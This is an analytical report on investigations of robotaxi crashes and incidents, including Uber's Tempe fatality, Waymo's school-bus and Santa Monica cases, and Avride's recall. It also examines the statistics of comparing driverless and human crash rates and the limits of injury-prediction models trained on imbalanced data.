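| What gets in | Accidents and incidents the board selects | Suspected defects | Crashes that meet the order's criteria and that companies report |
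| Main evidence | Logs, video, interviews, tests, company records | Company's answers, video and documents | Company's form and narrative |
| Public result | Probable cause and recommendations | Case summaries, letters and recall reports | One row per report |
| Power to act | Recommendations only | Recalls and civil penalties | Penalties for failing to report |
| Exposure data | No routine collection | On request, but seldom public | None |

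### Five seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test an ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash largely from logs that Uber supplied. The reconstruction begins 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was traveling at 44 mph and its radar detected the woman about 350 feet ahead.

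| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
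| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the SUV's lane; SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; emergency begins and software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowdown begins |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time to stop, but the software failed because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. None of these predictions put her in front of the SUV until the last second and a half. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified the person as a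 pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, defined as a situation that required unusually hard or sudden braking. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If hard braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the software would apply it. If not, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact.

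The earlier misclassification probably mattered more than the suppressed braking, which has attracted a lot of attention. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under that limit, an SUV that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

The operator was supposed to make up for these weaknesses. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But police obtained records from video-streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. A camera in the car recorded her looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. In a test under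 the same street lighting, a police officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The board then looked at why Uber had relied so heavily on one person. The company's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its ADS was driving. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It could check for distraction by watching video of its operators but rarely did, even though such checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

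The NTSB's statement of probable cause put the operator's distraction first. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug impairment, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB traced Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, 2019).

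A row in today's crash file would contain hardly any of this. An Avride report from February 2026, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, gives the city, month, vehicle and speed, states that the ADS was engaged, and briefly describes a pickup running a red light. A similar row for Tempe could have accurately described a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk at night and an operator taking the wheel just before impact. A reader would probably have blamed the pedestrian or the operator, and would not have learned that the software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than five seconds.

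Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also put a second operator back in each car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, so it is weaker evidence than the record of what the old software did.

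### A child and a series of school buses

The NTSB's current Waymo investigations concern a less serious crash and a series of incidents without a crash. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its crash report on January 28. NHTSA opened an evaluation, PE26001, the day it received the report.

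The two agencies' first accounts of the crash differ. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) reports that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the Waymo, describes a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed between it and the SUV ahead. If the board's account is right, the Waymo was passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, and a careful driver might have expected a child to appear between them.

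The Waymo had been traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. A car moving at 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo's speed in the school zone matters, but the preliminary report does not give it. NHTSA has said it will examine whether the car obeyed speed limits and showed appropriate caution near the school.

Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have struck the girl at about 14 mph, more than twice the robotaxi's impact speed, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). That may be correct for a driver who approached the same way, but a cautious driver might have approached more slowly. The NTSB has not endorsed the estimate.

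The school-bus case began with a news story about a Waymo in Atlanta that drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation, PE25013, on October 17, 2025. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) on the case says similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

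Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file when it recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. Its software had long included a feature that made a car move if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on November 17.

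But Waymos continued to pass school buses, and in at least one case a human contributed to the decision. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Fixing how the software handles priority vehicles could not have prevented the assistant's wrong answer, though a better-designed car might have stayed stopped despite it.

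The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station. On November 6, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix. NHTSA has not published a total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

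The NTSB has not announced a probable cause in either Waymo case, and on Koopman's timetable it is unlikely to do so before 2027. Its preliminary reports describe events without determining their causes, but some news outlets have treated the reports as final conclusions. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) did so in its headline, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) wrongly said that the board had cleared the car of reckless behaviour.

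### From 16 crash reports to a recall

NHTSA's investigation of Avride used the crash reports as the agency had intended. Avride is a small developer whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an evaluation, PE26003, after noticing a pattern in the company's reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Avride lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury, for a fleet of about 200 vehicles.

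NHTSA staff watched video of every crash. They saw cars change lanes into other vehicles or into their paths, fail to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator was in the driver's seat each time. The agency suspected "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" in the software.

NHTSA chose the 16 crashes because they involved similar driving faults. Its list omits the February report about the pickup that ran a red light, presumably because Avride's car did not appear to be at fault. The list therefore can't show what share of Avride's crashes involved bad driving by its software. The list has 18 entries for the 16 crashes because one crash appears in three versions.

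On June 26, NHTSA sent Avride questions about these crashes and any similar events. Avride reviewed the events together with its records of disengagements and near misses, which are not in the crash file, and replied on August 7. On August 13 its safety board decided the problem warranted a recall, and on August 19 Avride submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) to NHTSA, covering 223 vehicles. The recall came 15 weeks after NHTSA opened the evaluation.

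According to the recall report, Avride's cars could veer or merge into another lane without yielding or leaving enough room, with so little warning that the operator might not have time to intervene. Avride had already fixed this in updates that it finished installing on April 27, nine days before NHTSA opened its case. The investigation therefore did not prompt the main repair, but after it opened, Avride formally admitted the defect and issued a July update that warns operators of an impending collision.

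Avride's explanation is much less informative than the NTSB's account of Tempe. Avride attributes the fault to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software could make inaccurate maneuvers "with high confidence", but doesn't identify which part of the software was wrong. The recall also covers only sideways maneuvers, although NHTSA had raised concerns about failures to stop for vehicles and objects ahead.

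Even the number of incidents is unclear. According to Avride's report, NHTSA cited 21 when it opened the case, but the agency's own document gives 16. NHTSA may have added the other five before it sent its questions in June. Avride has said that its incidents per mile have steadily declined, according to The Machine Record, but the crash file doesn't include the mileage needed to check this.

### Investigations without a crash

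In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "clear pattern" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare edge cases.

The letter names no companies and gives no count of incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cited local reports that in late May a Waymo partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to an apartment fire in Dallas. Such a delay could lead to a death even if the robotaxi hits nothing. NHTSA told developers that it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, but it specified no penalties (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous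 vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026).

A member of the public can also prompt a review. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition, dated October 9, covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. At this stage, the agency is only deciding whether to grant the request for an investigation. The videos could show that a car was speeding, but not how often robotaxis speed, because the petitioner presumably did not submit footage of robotaxis that kept to the limit.

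### What one case can prove

These cases came to investigators' attention through a death, a child's injury, a news story, a run of similar reports and a set of videos. Undramatic failures on quiet streets are less likely to attract an investigation. Teoh and colleagues similarly say that the Uber and Cruise crashes may not represent Level 4 crashes generally. NHTSA's access to the whole crash file reduces this problem because its staff can spot a pattern among minor crashes, as they did with Avride, but only if those crashes are reported.

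NTSB investigations are also slow. The board adopted its Tempe report 20 months after the crash, and by then Uber had rewritten much of the relevant software. A final report on Waymo's school-bus incidents may likewise describe software the company no longer uses. The findings can still help other developers avoid similar mistakes.

The board's recommendations may have no effect. After the Tempe crash, it asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied within the 90 days that the NTSB (2019) had requested. But the Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes and does not require them to submit assessments before testing. The board also found that Arizona, where the crash happened, had still not created a safety-focused approval process for such tests.

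One well-documented case can nevertheless prove that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe crash showed that an ADS could detect a pedestrian for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Because all of Uber's Volvo test vehicles used the same system, investigators could reasonably infer that the others might fail in similar circumstances. They could not infer that another company's software had the same fault, although they would have good reason to ask whether it did.

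Estimating how often the mechanism causes a failure would require knowing how many similar situations the cars had handled. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, but the board's report has no count of those encounters. Suppose the fleet had met 10,000 jaywalkers and failed dangerously once. The 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of failures would run from about 0.025 to 5.6, which is a rate of about one in 400,000 encounters to one in 1,800. Even that range would be misleading if investigators had chosen the fleet because it had already had a failure.

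NHTSA's finding about Waymo and school buses also needs a denominator. Suppose NHTSA had identified 40 incidents in the two months before Waymo completed its fix, and 60 in the six school months afterwards. Most would have happened after the fix, but the monthly number would have halved, from 20 to 10, while Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled. The fix could then have prevented most incidents, but not all. Even one later incident in which a car moved off because it wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus would show that the original fault remained. Investigators would still need the number of bus encounters to tell how much the risk had fallen.

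## How can driverless and human crash rates be compared when reporting differs?

Comparing two crash rates requires the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. Most of the difficulty is in the crash counts, because companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, a robotaxi company had to report even a scratched bumper to NHTSA, whereas a human driver usually wouldn't report the same scratch to anyone. Ignoring this difference makes Waymo's driverless cars appear to crash 83% more often per mile than human drivers. IIHS accounted for it and found that they crash 68% less often.

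### How many crashes human drivers leave unreported

The standard estimate comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a NHTSA report by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023). It puts the total for 2019 at 14.2 million crashes, of which police records contain about 6.6 million. The missing 53% include crashes that drivers reported but police did not record because the damage was too slight. The damage threshold for a police report ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont.

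Police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property, 32% of those that injure someone and none of those that kill. Among injured people, the records miss 34% of those with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries, 6% of those with serious injuries and none of those with worse injuries.

These figures rest on fairly old evidence. In late 2009 and the first half of 2010, a NHTSA contractor interviewed about 2,300 households where the respondent had been in a crash within the past year, and asked whether they had told the police and their insurer. The answers suggested that 36% of damaged vehicles with no injured occupants went unreported. But insurers had received many more claims than the survey or the police data could account for, so NHTSA's analysts relied on the claims, which gave a figure of 60%. For injuries, Blincoe and colleagues took an earlier estimate that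 had counted only the people interviewed and multiplied it by 1.51 to include others hurt in the same vehicle. They then applied the resulting rates to more recent police data.

Waymo uses the injury figure in its analysis but says it is hard to put a confidence interval on an estimate assembled from so many sources. It also cites evidence that underreporting varies by place, so a national figure may be wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco.

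Dividing the police count by 1 − *u* corrects for *u*, the share of crashes missing from police records. The correction raises the human injury rate by 47% if 32% of injury crashes are missing, and more than doubles the rate for all crashes if 53% are missing.

### Ways to align the counts

Researchers can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the total for human drivers and compare the sum with all the crashes that driverless-vehicle companies report. Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the comparison assumes that the crashes people don't report to the police resemble the minor ones that companies report.

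Comparing only severe outcomes, such as serious injuries and air-bag deployments, avoids most of the guesswork about unreported crashes, because police probably hear about a larger share of severe crashes. But it leaves very few crashes to compare. Only three of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that IIHS judged reportable involved an injury known to be moderate or serious.

The remaining option is to read each driverless crash narrative and remove crashes that would not normally be reported to the police. Two of the IIHS researchers tried this in 2017 with Google's self-driving cars, checking whether each crash met the legal threshold for reporting. But people often ignore that threshold, so in the new study the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Even a minor impact can break a sensor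 and raise the repair bill above $1,000. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that companies report qualifying crashes more reliably than people do, because breaking the federal rules could damage their business, whereas a driver may not report a crash in order to keep insurance premiums down.

All of these methods need to count vehicles in crashes, rather than crashes, for both driverless and human-driven cars. In Waymo's example, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashes makes the robotaxi look twice as dangerous, although every car whose mileage was counted had one collision in 100 miles. This mistake is easy to make with national data, which for 2022 show 1.9 police-reported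 crashes but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

### What IIHS found

IIHS narrowed 1,692 federal records, covering 977 incidents, to 736 usable crashes. The excluded incidents included 107 with a human driving, 88 off public roads and 76 that were not really crashes, and some fell into more than one of these categories.

Teoh and colleagues then coded the narratives for whether each crash was reportable. At least two of the three authors had to agree on a case, and they discussed any case where no two agreed. An open air bag always made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22% of all those coded. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Zoox ten and other companies ten.

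IIHS calculated a crash rate from the 64 of Waymo's 89 crashes that happened in driverless operation. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways and come from police reports and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years.

| | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's reportable crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
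| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Injury crashes showed a larger gap, at 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, or 81% lower.

If human drivers had spread their miles across the four cities as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower. This adjustment is needed because the pooled human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most, while Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest. Comparing Waymo with the pooled rate could therefore overstate Waymo's advantage.

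Arizona's low threshold might also inflate the human rate in Phoenix, since police there record damage that police in California could ignore. The threshold should not much affect injury crashes, and Waymo's injury crash rate in Phoenix was also about 81% lower than the human rate.

### Three answers from the same crashes

Of the 736 usable crashes, 372 involved a Waymo with no human driver. These Waymos drove 49.96 million miles, a rate of 7.45 crashes per million miles. The results below all use these crashes and the same police data on human drivers.

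| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Waymo crashes against police-reported human crashes | 7.45 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| All Waymo crashes against twice the police-reported human crashes | 7.45 | 8.12 | 8% lower |
| Police-reportable Waymo crashes against police-reported human crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The first comparison is wrong because it compares nearly every contact that damaged a Waymo with the minority of human crashes that reached police files. IIHS judged 308 of the 372 contacts too minor for a reasonable person to have reported, and the human count leaves out most crashes of that kind.

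Doubling the human crash rate roughly corrects for unreported crashes and is better than no correction, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 55% of vehicles in crashes are missing from police records, slightly more than the share of crashes that are missing. Using that figure would raise the human rate to 9.1 per million and put Waymo 18% below it, compared with 8% when the rate is doubled.

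Even a better multiplier would not make the human and Waymo counts comparable, because the human crashes it adds are ones that a driver remembered in an interview or filed an insurance claim for. Waymo's reports include contacts so minor that many drivers would soon forget them. If 41% of the 372 crashes changed the vehicles' velocities by less than 1 mph, as in Waymo's current data, excluding them would put Waymo's rate 46% below the doubled human rate.

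The IIHS comparison is the defensible one of the three because it is meant to compare the same kind of crash for driverless and human-driven vehicles. It also doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report. However, the 68% figure depends on how accurately three researchers interpreted the crash narratives.

### Could the coding have produced the result?

Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if it had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. For that to be the case, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they judged not reportable, or nearly half. They also counted every uncertain case as reportable. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate.

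Jang used a language model to make the same judgment and classified 26.8% of a similar set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's driverless crash count rose in the same proportion, it would go from 64 to about 79, and Waymo's driverless crash rate would be 61% below the human rate. Jang considers 26.8% a lower bound because the narratives are missing facts.

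IIHS also checked its coding against the form's information on police involvement. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes it judged reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the coding was consistent and, if anything, counted too many crashes against Waymo, because many of the counted crashes have no recorded police involvement. But the police were also involved in about 92 of the 577 crashes that IIHS dismissed. That brings the total with police involvement to roughly 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 that IIHS counted, so the check does not really show that IIHS counted too many.

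Police may have come to some of those 92 crashes only because a driverless car was blocking the road, and police involvement does not always lead to a crash report. But even if all such crashes belonged in the count and the 16% applied to Waymo's 308, Waymo would have 49 more crashes and a rate of 2.26 per million miles, still 44% below that of human drivers. Disagreements about how to code crashes could therefore change the gap considerably, but are unlikely to close it.

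### Where the numbers run out

The overall result rests on 64 crashes, and splitting them by type leaves very few in each group. Waymo had only three with cyclists, for example, which is why the ratio of 1.19 has an interval as wide as 0.38 to 3.69. The usual approximation for such an interval multiplies and divides the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/k + 1/h))

where k is the number of Waymo crashes and h the number of human ones. Human drivers had 11,198 crashes with cyclists, so 1/h is negligible and the width depends almost entirely on Waymo's three. The factor comes to 3.1, and dividing and multiplying 1.19 by it gives the published limits.

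With one Waymo crash, the interval extends above and below the estimated ratio by a factor of about 7, and with 64 crashes the factor is about 1.3. Waymo's single pedestrian crash puts its rate at 0.24 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. If Waymo's observed rate for some type of crash were half the human rate, the interval would exclude equal rates only if Waymo had about eight or more crashes of that type, and most types in the study had fewer.

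The study's abstract reports that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. The finding that Waymos rarely run into the car ahead is more certain, even though it is based on only two crashes. Human drivers would have had about 22 such crashes over the same distance, and the upper limit of the interval for Waymo's rate is 0.37 times the human rate.

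### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark in its latest analysis, which covers more than five times as many miles. Waymo staff did the analysis and maintain the web page that presents it. The methods have passed peer review, but *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the company's latest journal paper on the subject, covers only the first 56.7 million miles, and nearly four fifths of the mileage on the page is more recent.

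To account for underreporting, Waymo raises the human injury rate using the 32% estimate from Blincoe and colleagues, but it does not adjust the rates for air bag deployments or serious injuries. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle or the vehicle was properly parked, because police data would not count that vehicle as involved.

Without the underreporting correction, the reduction in injury crashes is about 74% instead of 82%. The 82% reduction in air-bag deployments involves no correction. It is probably the strongest of Waymo's results, because an air-bag deployment means the same thing in company reports and police files.

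In some cities, the choice of human benchmark has a larger effect than the underreporting correction. The table gives human injury crashes per million miles, including fatal crashes, as IIHS and Waymo calculate them. The last column shows Waymo's figure without its underreporting correction, so that it can be compared with the IIHS figure.

| | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected |
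|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while most of Waymo's driving during the study was in the city itself. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how the effect of this weighting changed in San Francisco. During early testing, Waymo drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch it moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate on its mix of streets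 rose to over 30% above the county average.

Waymo's benchmark is therefore probably closer to the streets its cars use, but it also makes the company look better, and that paper's five authors all work for Waymo. A harsher test applies the IIHS human rates to Waymo's current mileage in the four cities. Waymo's injury rate is then about 68% lower than the human rate with the underreporting correction and 54% lower without it. Even the 54% figure is biased against Waymo, because it compares every injury alleged in a company report with only the human-driver injuries that reached the police.

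Insurance claims can be compared without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

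### Independence and the RAVE checklist

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* described the IIHS study as independent. The analysis was independent, but IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash narratives. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result, because Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported. The narratives are a greater concern, since a company that consistently played down damage would have fewer crashes judged reportable.

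*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), which compares automated vehicles with a benchmark after deployment. Its authors, who came from a working group that met in Washington in January 2024, include staff of Waymo, IIHS, Cruise, insurers and several universities.

The checklist recommends that researchers use comparable crash and mileage data for automated and human-driven vehicles, publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and quantify the uncertainty. If they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the option that makes the automated vehicle look worse. IIHS followed this advice when it counted the "maybes".

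Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash looks like the same gain as an increase from 750,000 to a million, but the first halves the crash rate and the second cuts it by only a quarter.

The paper also warns against assuming that results for minor crashes hold for severe ones, which often have different causes. The 68% figure from IIHS mostly reflects crashes in which nobody was hurt, so it is weak evidence about deaths.

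The checklist helps find weak points in a study, but following it does not guarantee a sound comparison. Some of its recommendations allow choices as large as the one between the two San Francisco benchmarks. Waymo publishes an assessment of its own methods against the list.

### Different roads and conditions

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that use mileage above raw incident counts, but notes that the quality of the comparison still depends on how well places and driving conditions are matched. The IIHS comparison matches them only loosely, because it excludes freeways but does not adjust for speed limits.

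Dense city streets tend to have more crashes per mile than quieter areas, even if the crashes are less severe, so driving on slower streets doesn't necessarily favour Waymo on total crashes. It is more likely to make Waymo look better on injuries, which may partly explain why Waymo's advantage is larger for injuries than for total crashes.

Differences in when Waymos and humans drive may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymos may have trouble at night, or a robotaxi service may do more of its driving then, when crash rates are higher for everyone. Mileage by time of day would distinguish between these explanations, but the public figures for human driving are annual totals.

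Jang describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that matched automated-vehicle and human-driver crashes by the conditions in which they occurred, without using mileage. Automated vehicles had fewer crashes in most situations but about five times as many at dawn and dusk. The study pooled ADS vehicles with cars that had only driver assistance, so it can't show whether driverless Waymos also crash more at dawn and dusk.

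The mileage estimates for human drivers also have faults. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal estimate fell by 18% for Phoenix and rose by 29% for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the states report mileage. They found that these shifts did not alter their conclusions, but the shifts make single-year results for those cities unreliable.

The average human driver is the right benchmark for judging how road safety changes when robotaxis replace ordinary driving. One objection is that this benchmark is too easy, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and IIHS accepts that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". Someone choosing between a Waymo and driving sober might want a stricter benchmark, but nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

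### Empty cars and extra miles

Besides lowering the number of injuries, empty robotaxis might lower the number of reportable crashes, since nobody is aboard to be hurt or to call the police. Waymo does not publish separate mileage for trips with passengers, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for occupied cars, but it can be estimated under different assumptions. Occupied Waymos had 33 of the 64 reportable crashes. If they drove half of the 50 million miles, their rate was 1.32 per million miles, almost the same as for the whole fleet. If they drove only a third, it was about 2.0, still half the human rate.

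Empty miles also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. At the rates they found, a Waymo could drive about three miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before the number of crashes went up. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, which it considers unrealistic, but this assumes that its rides replace car trips. A ride that someone would otherwise have taken by train replaces no human driving, so it adds to the total crash risk on the road.

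### Other operators

These results cannot be extended to other companies, and IIHS cautions that they may not hold for Waymo in new cities. The federal data suggest that fleets may differ. IIHS judged 35% of Cruise's crashes reportable, about twice Waymo's share, but that does not show that Cruise crashed more often per mile.

Cruise had 32 reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco, but the federal crash file doesn't include how many miles its cars drove there without a human driver. If they had driven 13 million miles, Cruise's crash rate would have equalled the human rate of 2.40 per million miles. Its rate would have been twice as high with half that mileage and half as high with double the mileage.

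## What happens to injury-prediction models trained on so few serious crashes?

Injury-prediction models start from a crash that has already happened, so they don't need mileage data and can't show how often robotaxis crash. They use facts such as the speed limit, the lighting and what the vehicle hit to estimate how badly anyone was hurt. They could help a regulator decide which reports to read first, or help a developer choose which kinds of crash to test for. Most ADS reports already state the worst injury, so the prediction is mainly useful when the severity is unknown or the crash was simulated. For the other reports, the model is mainly useful for identifying conditions associated with injury.

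Injury-prediction models trained on the present data learn very little about the injuries that matter most. In tests by Li and colleagues, their model, one of the most careful, did not correctly identify any crash with a moderate or worse injury.

### How to score 90% by ignoring the data

Li and colleagues merged 2,295 reports from July 2021 to June 2025 into 1,520 incidents, close to the 1,493 that Espeland counted for the same period. They then dropped 43 that had an unusable injury label or lacked other data. Of the remaining 1,477 crashes, 1,336 injured nobody, 109 caused a minor injury and 32 caused a moderate or worse one. If even five of the 43 discarded crashes belonged in the worst group, the study lost about one in seven of the crashes in that group.

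This is class imbalance, in which one outcome far outnumbers the others. A model that always predicts "no injury" would be right in 1,336 of the 1,477 cases, an accuracy of 90.5%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the model's recall (the share of true cases it finds) over the three classes, counting each class equally. The same model finds all of the uninjured crashes and none of the others, so its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 33.3%.

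The best model in the study had an accuracy of 87.4%, which is lower than that of a program that always predicts the most common outcome. Its balanced accuracy, a fairer measure because it gives every outcome equal weight, was 37.7%, slightly higher than that program's.

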